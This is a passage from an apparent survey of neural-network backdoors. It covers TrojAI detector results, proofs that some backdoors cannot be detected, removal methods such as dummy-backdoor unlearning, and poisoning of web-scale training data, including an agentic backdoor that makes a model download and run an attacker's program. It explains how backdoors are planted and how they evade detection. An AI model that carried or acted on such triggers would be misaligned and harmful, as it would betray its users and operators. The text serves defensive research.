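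| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | – | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds are the most informative. The first used two network designs and one dataset, so the hidden models closely resembled the labelled ones, and the linear classifier did as well as trigger inversion. The second mixed several datasets and designs, and the linear classifier did little better than guessing, while trigger inversion's score fell by only 0.03. Results also depended on the choice of statistics. On the PDF round, ICSI scored 0.99, while another team that used histograms of the weights and their singular values scored only 0.67.

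ICSI's weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A small network needs its weights for its main task, so a backdoor requires conspicuous changes to some of them, whereas a large network can spread the same behaviour over many tiny changes. They rightly urge caution, because larger models also yield more statistics, which require more labelled examples, and different designs are hard to compare. Their weight-analysis results include no large language models, so the claim that the method weakens at that scale is an extrapolation from smaller networks. Later work compared fine-tuned language models with their base models more selectively.

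### The price of looking for the trigger

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. They count its results as acceptable in more than half of all rounds. The method's best AUC was 0.91 to 0.93 in the image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, and 0.92 to 0.95 in the text rounds of 2021 and early 2022.

The case for trigger inversion is arguable, because some of the detectors in the list of results work differently. The method for the lava agents measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to each part of what it sees and, according to the final report, does not explicitly invert a trigger. One of the two language-model entries with perfect scores looks for text that the model has memorised unusually well. The case for trigger inversion is strongest in the February 2023 object-detection round, where an actual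 trigger search beat every weight-based entry by a wide margin.

Searching takes far more computation per model. ICSI's program took between 9 and 50 minutes to process all the models in nearly every round in the table, although the February 2023 round took 34 hours. In the August 2022 round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, needed an average of 50 hours for one object detector, because the detector proposes many boxes in every picture and the scanner has to consider each box with every pair of true and false labels. ODSCAN, a scanner from a team led by Purdue University, reduced this to a few hundred seconds by trying all the boxes for a few steps and then continuing only with the promising ones. K-Arm, from the same group, applies a similar idea to image classifiers. It keeps returning to the labels whose patches are small or shrinking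 fast, rather than finishing the search for one label before starting the next, and it cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with the older scanners.

Weight analysis also requires a lot of computation, which the defender must do in advance. NIST needed 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train one of its simpler models, such as an image classifier. At that rate, the 288 training models of the September 2022 round would take about 1,400 to 2,900 hours. The result is also less useful, since weight analysis gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, whereas a successful trigger search produces an input that anyone can try on the model. One team suggested screening large numbers of models by their weights and running a trigger search only on the suspicious ones, which seems sensible if the first screen misses few backdoors. Neither method is safe from an adaptive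 attacker. Another part of the programme showed that a backdoor can escape gradient-based trigger searches without becoming less effective.

### Detectors that worked on their own round

NIST warns on the leaderboard pages that a score applies only to the dataset used to compute it and does not indicate a detector's general quality. To find out how much this matters, the test team took detectors submitted to the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 (the second, third and fourth) and ran each on the models from the other two rounds.

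The best team's second-round detectors did well on the second round, poorly on the fourth, and somewhat less poorly on the third. Several of the team's third-round detectors also worked on the second round, but none worked well on the fourth. Its fourth-round detectors did well on the fourth round, and some also did well on the second and reasonably on the third. Another team's third-round detectors worked only on the third round.

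Later versions of the first team's detector covered more rounds, which Reese and colleagues count as progress towards general detectors, but by then the team had seen training models from the earlier rounds. Users need a detector that works on models made after it was built. In this comparison, no detector did well on a round that came after its own, even though all three rounds involved the same task, image classification.

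The test team also looked for *overfitting*, where a detector learns the peculiarities of its training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In the fourth round, three successive submissions from the leading team scored very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the target. Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout set, so the teams apparently had not used repeated submissions to overfit the test set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) had reached the same conclusion after the first round, when several teams met the target on the holdout models.

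The evidence that methods transfer poorly between domains is less formal. The test team could not run an image detector on a text model, because each detector expects a particular kind of input and output. The evidence comes mainly from the teams having to rework a method for each new kind of model, and from their uneven scores. One detector, which examined how the weights would change in response to candidate triggered inputs, reached an AUC of 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on PDF malware detectors but only 0.51 on object detectors. The sensitivity method for agents was an exception. It scored 0.98 on the random-lava round without adjustment, although the new environment was still a grid with lava in it.

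### When the backdoor works only some of the time

A backdoor with a low attack success rate is less useful to an attacker, but it might be harder to find. NIST examined this indirectly in the February 2021 image round. For each of the 14 best detectors, it trained a *decision tree*, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to predict whether the detector would be right about a model. It then measured how much each property of the model affected the result.

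Backdoored models that were less accurate on triggered images were harder to detect. On the test images, this property shifted detection accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points for one team's detectors and 7.8 for the other's. This evidence is only suggestive, because the analysts had not varied the property deliberately and their roughly 300 models covered a tiny part of some 900 million possible combinations of settings. Puzzlingly, they also found that detection became harder as the trigger appeared in a larger fraction of the training images. NIST also left out models that missed its accuracy criteria, so the rounds probably contained few of the weakest backdoors, and the headline scores may overstate how well the detectors find them.

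A backdoor in a language model can be harmful even if it has a low success rate. Reese and colleagues cite *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark in which backdoors that seldom worked by themselves still made models considerably easier to jailbreak.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

The programme's most awkward discovery was that clean models often behave as if they had backdoors. A classifier whose training pictures always show cows in meadows may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can then add grass to a picture to get it classified as a cow, just as they would use a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts *natural Trojans*.

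They caused false alarms throughout the programme, as did ordinary errors and *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. NIST trained accurate models that resisted adversarial examples to reduce the problem, but the teams still had to build filters. How often a recovered patch works is not enough to tell whether a model has a backdoor. ODSCAN reports patches that fooled clean object detectors more than half the time, while the patches recovered from backdoored ones often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time.

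Ex-Ray, a filter from the Purdue-led team, asks what a recovered patch changes inside the network. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes a classifier label horses as deer. Ex-Ray proceeds as follows:

1. It takes clean pictures of both animals and looks for the smallest group of neurons whose activations, when swapped between horse and deer pictures, also swap the labels. These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the two animals.
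2. It does the same with the horse pictures before and after adding the patch.
3. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, Ex-Ray considers the patch natural. It may simply have painted antlers on the horse. If they differ, it reports a planted backdoor.

The filter improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 per cent, Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent and a third scanner by 2 to 15 per cent. It relies on a planted trigger looking different from a real feature of the target class. But an attacker can choose an ordinary feature as the trigger, such as a red car in the picture, and a filter of this kind might then classify a real backdoor as harmless.

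A positive result from a trigger search therefore shows that a small change makes the model misbehave, but not whether somebody planted that weakness. The difference affects what the owner should do, because a planted backdoor casts doubt on everything else from the same supplier, whereas a shortcut learned from ordinary data calls for better training data. TrojAI's scoring counted a model as "clean" if NIST had not planted anything in it, so a detector lost points for reporting a natural weakness that a buyer would probably want to know about.

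### Removal and large language models

In its second phase the programme also asked teams to remove backdoors, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. NIST scored each repaired model by *fidelity*:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. A perfect repair scores 1. NIST set the first factor to 1 for clean models, so a treatment that leaves them unchanged still earns points.

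The image results were encouraging. The best method in the final report's comparison reduced the success rate of triggered inputs to 7 per cent and kept accuracy on clean inputs at 96 per cent or more. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as both 0.94 and 0.97. The method adds a second network, trained on 288 labelled models, that corrects the activations for each input by comparing them with those for 300 reference images. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so it suppresses the backdoor without removing it. Deleting weights gave a fidelity of 0.52 and ruined many clean models.

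For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. In a leaderboard snapshot from that round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average attack success rate of 66 per cent. NIST's own example program scored 0.45. One team reduced the attack success rate to 41 per cent, but its models then scored 25 per cent on MMLU, the same as guessing. These results strongly support the conclusion that complete removal is unsolved. The related warning that a defender can never be sure a repaired model is clean doesn't depend on them. NIST could measure the remaining attack success rate because it knew the triggers, which a real defender usually doesn't know.

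The conclusion on detection in language models is much harder to reconcile with the results. Two teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round, but Reese and colleagues write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

One of those entries was BAIT, from the Purdue-led team, which searches for the payload to avoid the much larger search for a trigger. If a model has been trained to produce a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the next word unusually probable, even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a batch of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues all of them with the same highly probable text. In the team's wider tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared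 with 0.61 for the older search methods the team had adapted.

But the perfect scores come from a round with 12 test models. A detector that misjudges one model in ten would still get all 12 right more than a quarter of the time. The payloads in that round were fixed sentences of the kind BAIT looks for, whereas a backdoor like the capital-city model's has no fixed sentence to find. The final report's list of trigger-inversion results does not include the larger language-model round of October 2024, which had 136 test models.

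The harder attacks that Reese and colleagues describe are triggered by an abstract concept or the course of a conversation. They cite work in which researchers from the programme's own test team planted backdoors triggered by a topic such as computer science, so the threat is real. Their claim that detection is infeasible still rests on a judgement about where attacks are heading, and so does their advice to combine checks on data and origin with filtering and monitoring after deployment. The advice is reasonable given how poorly detectors performed on unfamiliar models, but TrojAI did not test such a combination.

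## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected, 2022 to 2026

TrojAI showed that many existing detectors fail, but someone could still invent one that works. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors escape every detector that runs in a realistic time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe.

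Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own records and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this service to applicants. Working out the alteration requires the key, whereas anyone who types "Quartz ledger:" can activate the backdoor in the capital-city model.

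### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. An auditor receives a model from one of them and has to say which. The two procedures are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient auditor can do noticeably better than guessing. For an auditor A that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored, the requirement is

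|Pr[A(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[A(honest) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

The left side is the auditor's *advantage*, which is 0 for an auditor who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. Here n is the size of the problem, for example how many numbers describe an input. "Efficient" means the auditor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

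*Black-box undetectability* and *white-box undetectability* apply this test to auditors with black-box and white-box access, respectively. Here, the white-box auditor also has the training data.

### The two theorems of 2022

The first theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model, whatever training procedure produced it. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and its existence is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. That assumption is enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

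In the proof, a triggered input corresponds to a valid signature. An auditor who found even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree would have forged a signature. Collecting other people's triggered inputs doesn't help the auditor find a new one, because old signatures can't be used to sign a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

An auditor who can examine the weights might recognise the signature check, because the proof's construction does not disguise it inside the network. The auditor could then conclude that there is a backdoor, even without being able to activate it.

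The second theorem closes that route, but only for models that learn over *random features*. In such a model, the training program draws the weights of a single hidden layer at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights. The theorem shows that a dishonest trainer can follow the agreed procedure exactly, on the agreed data, and still plant a white-box undetectable backdoor by tampering with the random draw.

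This theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. One of the problems is to estimate the distance from the origin to the nearest other grid point. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this, even on a quantum computer, and the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on that difficulty. A second version of the theorem covers networks built from *ReLU* units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. It assumes that *sparse PCA* is hard. This is the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly longer in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

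Both versions use a *reduction*, which shows that an efficient detector for these backdoors could be used to solve the hard problem. Someone could turn an instance of the problem into a model that is backdoored or clean depending on the answer, then run the detector on the model to find that answer. So either no such detector exists or the problem is much easier than anyone thinks. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues as well as to methods nobody has invented yet.

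### What the theorems leave open

The white-box theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer of frozen random weights. Developers normally start from random weights too, but then train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive such training. The guarantee also describes only what happens as n becomes large, so it does not give the number of years an auditor would need for a network of a particular size.

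An undetectable backdoor is useful only if it lets its owner do something that others can't. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that the lattice-based backdoor doesn't, because someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that fool the model even better than those made with the key. The paper credits this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The theorem remains true, but the loan firm's customers could find such alterations without buying them from the firm.

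The random-features backdoor is also easy to copy, because the alteration is the same for every input. Anyone who saw one application before and after the change could make the same change to any other.

The bank could try to prevent the attack, rather than detect it, by demanding a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed training. The proof would have to cover the random numbers too, since they are all the attacker needs to change. The bank could supply them itself, or several independent parties could generate them together. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training. They consider the problem harder when the firm also contributes expertise, because then there is no agreed procedure to check against.

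### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

An auditor with unlimited computing time might still detect a backdoor that is computationally undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a *statistical* version of undetectability that holds even against this auditor. They measure the *total variation distance* between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any auditor could have in telling them apart.

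Their networks can have many layers but must meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

This backdoor also differs from the one in the loan example in that the key holder can change any input substantially and the network will still treat it as almost identical to the original. In a face-recognition system, this might make two different pictures pass as a match. Networks of this type without a backdoor also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently.

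The distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrate the method on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 numbers to 256. For that layer the formula gives √(256/784) ≈ 0.57, which would still allow an auditor a large advantage. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require an input 10,000 times as long as the layer's output. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for real networks to future work.

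In their other experiments, on single random layers, Bogdanov and colleagues compared the planted pairs with the closest that three search algorithms could find. The planted pairs were roughly 200 to 400 million times closer together. But they acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer applies at such strengths. They think it plausible that efficient auditors would still fail, but have not proved it.

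The second condition excludes most ordinary classifiers because they have to compress their data at some point to reduce it to a few labels. The demonstration network therefore outputs a long list of numbers describing each picture instead of a label.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) deals with image classifiers that people download, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Nobody can specify what the weights of an honestly trained classifier should look like, so a proof has no clean baseline to compare the backdoored weights with. The paper instead compares the backdoored model with a harmless model whose weights have had random noise added. If the noise is small enough, the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, and any sound detector must pass it. Telling the backdoored model from the noisy one is then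 at least as hard as sparse PCA. In tests on nine combinations of network and dataset, three detectors including Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing, and the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

The eight-point drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the proof if the noisy model is supposed to answer like the original, and it could make an auditor who knows the original's accuracy suspicious. The requirement that a detector be sound also matters a great deal. Without it, a repository could reject every model with unexplained noise in its weights. This would turn away some harmless models, but few people would complain because honest developers seldom add noise to a finished classifier. An auditor who has the original can also see that the weights differ without solving any hard problem. The theorem is strongest against someone who has only the suspect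 model and refuses to raise false alarms.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 proof for language models by Kalavasis and others that relies on a much more demanding tool, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. This obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and even the models without a backdoor in that proof must contain scrambled programs. No proof so far covers a language model trained in the normal way.

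### Backdoors that training has to learn

All these proofs assume an attacker who can set the weights, or at least the random numbers used to produce them. Many attackers can't do either. Someone who only poisons data has to rely on the developer's own training program to build the backdoor, so they can only install backdoors that the network can learn through training.

Khilar attributes the argument to Kaneko. A backdoored model needs some internal test that decides whether the trigger is present. An attacker who builds the model can make that test a signature check that nobody could learn from examples. If the attacker only poisons data, the training program has to learn the test from the poisoned examples. The poisoning therefore works only if the test is learnable, in which case a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct it too.

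Keeping the trigger rule secret is therefore not enough to protect the attacker, because some secret rules can be learned from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) illustrates this with two rules whose secrets are equally well kept, each of which decides whether a list of numbers counts as a trigger. In the first, the secret is a single position in the list, which a learner can find by trying each position and keeping one that fits the examples. In the second, the secret is a whole list of random numbers, and learning the rule is as hard as a problem from lattice cryptography.

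Goldwasser and colleagues had already remarked that data poisoning probably can't produce backdoors that are undetectable in their sense, given how well spectral signatures had worked.

The first half of Kaneko's argument seems solid. A training program can't install a rule that it can't learn, so an attacker who only supplies data can't plant signature-like triggers. The second half is more doubtful, because the training program had poisoned examples and the defender usually has none. Running the model on random inputs won't make up for this if triggers are rare. In the test with the two hidden rules, half of all inputs count as triggers, so examples are easy to find, but a random sequence of four tokens matches "Quartz ledger:" only about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ tries. The defender must instead get the missing information from the weights, and knowing that a rule is learnable doesn't tell them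 how to do that.

Results in practice are also mixed. Khilar considers recovering triggers from weights alone an instance of Kaneko's claim, although some attackers who knew that method defeated it. TrojAI's image classifiers had learned their backdoors from training images that contained triggers, and detectors still failed on rounds they had not been built for. So a learned backdoor leaves traces, but current tools may not find them.

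Christiano and others link defence to learnability with a formula that uses the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules of the form "approve every loan below a certain limit" has a VC dimension of 1. For any single loan, some rule in the class approves it and another rejects it, but for two loans of different sizes, no rule rejects the smaller and approves the larger.

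In Khilar's summary, the best confidence a defender can reach is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

Here ε is the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the clean one, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". A confidence of ½ is no better than random guessing.

Flexibility affects whether a defender can expose a backdoor by training a fresh model on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, then comparing the two models on a suspicious input. If the class is simple, a few examples are enough to determine the function, and they are unlikely to include the backdoor, so the fresh model gives the clean answer where the suspect model does not. A flexible class requires far more examples, and some of them may include the backdoor even if ε is small.

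With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one ordinary input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender can be nearly certain. But the VC dimension of a neural network usually grows at least as fast as its number of weights. With a billion weights and the same backdoor, the product is about 1,000, and the formula gives only ½. The formula therefore offers little assurance to the owner of a large language model, unless the model in practice behaves like a member of a much simpler class.

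The formula also leaves out computing time, though Khilar mentions a more encouraging result for decision trees, where a defender can work from the tree's structure without submitting any inputs. No comparable result exists yet for neural networks.

Kaneko's argument is a good reply to the proofs when developers train the model themselves and the concern is poisoned web text or purchased training data. It doesn't help against a contractor, an employee with access to the weights, or a stranger who uploads a finished model, because any of them could build a backdoor directly.

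### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible for certain tasks. The bank runs the classifier on several copies of an application, each with small random changes, and averages the answers. If the firm's alteration to the application is much smaller than the random changes, it has little effect on the average.

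Let σ be the size of the random changes. The theorem guarantees that two inputs less than σ apart get nearly the same averaged answer, and that the averaging adds only a limited error, which increases with σ. It holds for any classifier, including one the attacker designed, but it assumes that the correct answer changes smoothly as the input changes. The averaging does not stop an attacker who can make alterations larger than σ without being noticed, and a very large σ makes the classifier useless.

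Goldwasser and others extended the idea in 2024, again placing conditions on the correct answers rather than on the suspect model. If the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, a defender can reconstruct the answer to one input from the model's answers to others. For example, if the correct answer were exactly linear in the input x, the defender could pick a random r, query the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. The attacker may have tampered with the answer for x, but each of these queries looks random and is unlikely to trigger the backdoor. Neither theory applies much to chatbots, because replies to written questions follow no such pattern and a phrase like "Quartz ledger:" has no obvious slightly noisy version to average over.

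Defenders usually try to remove backdoors from language models by training them further, with modest results, as in TrojAI's removal round. This method also cannot be guaranteed to work in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any neural network there is another of similar size that gives identical answers but does not change at all under further training by gradient descent. A defender would presumably notice that the training had no effect, but any backdoor would remain.

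Two experiments from 2026 nevertheless had considerable success removing backdoors whose triggers the removal procedure did not use. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* builds on the observation that backdoors with the same purpose resemble one another inside the model. The paper measured how adding a trigger changed the activations, then scored how similar the direction of change was for different triggers, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types often still scored 0.6 to 0.8.

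They used this resemblance to try to remove a backdoor that they treated as unknown, which was designed to make the model comply with harmful requests. The defender first uses 200 examples to train a second, "dummy" backdoor with the same purpose into the model, with a trigger the defender chooses. The defender then uses another 200 examples to train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger. They hoped this would remove the unknown backdoor along with the dummy.

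It largely did in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights. The table gives the attack success rate on 99 harmful requests containing the unknown trigger.

| Unknown trigger | Before treatment | After ordinary training on refusals | After removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

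The comparison with ordinary refusal training suggests that the dummy trigger contributes something beyond additional refusal training. Results for two other models of about seven billion weights were similar. The side effects were small for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10, a larger drop than the paper's summary suggests. The success rate is a rough measure because the researchers counted every reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack.

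The defence depends mainly on the defender knowing what the backdoor is for. When the researchers used a dummy that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. A defender worried about harmful requests might therefore fail to remove the capital-city model's flattery. The paper suggests planting several dummies for different purposes, but warns that this may require more computation and make the model less useful. It did not test the defence against attackers who know about it and design a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

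Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how far removing a backdoor with one purpose also removes backdoors with other purposes. They used six models from three families, with one to eight billion weights. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

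They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary web text in which one sample in a hundred contained the trigger, followed by its normal continuation. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. Twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were enough. They also trained a control model on the same kind of text without triggers to check whether the backdoors would fade by themselves, and in Llama-3.1-8B they did not.

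Removing the German backdoor or either of the case-changing backdoors from that model also suppressed the French one, but removing "BOB" left it almost intact. The two fixed-sentence backdoors persisted most, with average success rates close to 100 per cent after backdoors from other groups were removed. Bouger and colleagues propose that removal carries over when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model, and they suggest that fixed sentences rely on some broader or more robust mechanism. The TrojAI scanner BAIT is, however, designed to find fixed sentences.

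Transfer between backdoors that switch language and those that change case is greater than the dummy experiment suggests, which gives some hope to defenders who can only guess at the attacker's purpose. But the same team planted most of these backdoors, using triggers of the same form, and defenders could not count on such similarity with a real attacker. The Gaperon models are a partial exception, since their language-switching backdoors dated from the original pre-training.

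Both experiments also used backdoors that the models had learned from examples. This may be why the backdoors were similar enough for the removal of one to carry over to another, since training tends to reuse the mechanisms a model already has for refusing requests or choosing a language. An attacker who constructs the weights directly doesn't need to reuse those mechanisms, and nobody has yet shown that removing a dummy backdoor would disturb one built this way.

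## Poisoned web data and the auditing of training sets, 2023 to 2026

An attacker who can only supply data must first get it into someone's training set. Most early poisoning research assumed the attacker could do this. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined this step for ten popular datasets and found it surprisingly cheap.

### The page behind the link

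Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses paired with captions, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion entries. Users must download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list, and by then some of the images have changed. Domain names also expire, and a new owner can put anything at the old addresses.

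Carlini and colleagues calculated that someone could control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M by buying expired domains for 60 dollars a year. In a private copy of the dataset, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent) made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. To find out whether anyone still downloaded images from the old lists of web addresses, they bought some of the expired domains, served no images and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner of the domains could have poisoned.

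They also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains where both the images and the owner had changed since the dataset's release. They found one such domain in the dataset they could check most thoroughly, and it belonged to a domain speculator who returned an advertisement for every request.

The remedy is the kind of hash that identifies a model file. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image next to its address, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. Nobody can then swap an image unnoticed, but the program also discards images that a website has only resized or compressed. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of one dataset from 2018, with 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online by 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62 per cent of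 those still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A *perceptual* hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a replacement image that still matches.

Two of the ten datasets already had such hashes, though most download programs ignored them. Six more added hashes after the researchers alerted the maintainers. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper have none.

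Hashes don't protect against malicious edits to Wikipedia, which developers download as periodic full copies. A copy can include a malicious edit that volunteers revert minutes later, and the official hash will match the vandalised text. Carlini and colleagues suggest delaying each copy by a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that English Wikipedia's editors revert half of all malicious edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five.

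Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which developers take much of their training text, is harder to protect because it has no trusted earlier version to take hashes from and no editors to correct it.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

How much this matters depends on how many documents an attacker needs. Researchers used to express the amount as a share of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, and a larger training set would require more. If attackers needed a fixed share, the size of modern datasets would protect against poisoning.

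Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens. The datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

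A poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and a stretch of random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, given the text before it. A perplexity of 20 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

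The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with no visible effect on the attack.

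A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and a trigger that switched the output from English to German. The researchers resumed its training from the halfway point with poison shares between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly on their share. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples processed for each update of the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

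Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. At all three dataset sizes they tried, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch languages more than 80 per cent of the time. They fitted a formula to these results in which the required number of poisoned examples grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, but they warn that other formulas might fit as well.

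The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is near-constant only while the training settings stay the same. With a GPT-3.5 Turbo dataset of 1,000 examples, increasing the size of the training steps sixteenfold lowered that number from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

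Souly and colleagues also trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, to simulate the safety training that a real model receives. Between 50 and 100 such examples considerably weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same training brought its success rate in Pythia close to zero. This is encouraging, but the training targeted the exact behaviour that the trigger produced, and a developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is can't target it as precisely.

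The experiments leave two large gaps. Writing gibberish is about the simplest possible payload, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one would require more examples. The experiments also only went up to models with 13 billion weights, far smaller than today's largest models.

### Tests with harder payloads

The first gap soon drew objections. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes data poisoning more plausible, but notes that it doesn't show 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

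Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a payload of that more dangerous kind, a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the pre-training data and used clean data in the three later stages of training.

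With 0.1 per cent poison, the backdoor survived all three. The largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts when the trigger was a certain type of ordinary file path, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of symbols. The scoring favours the attacker, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Without the trigger, the command almost never appeared.

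But 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare-string trigger, with one training run for each amount. Their lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, and the other counts are calculated from that figure.

| Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
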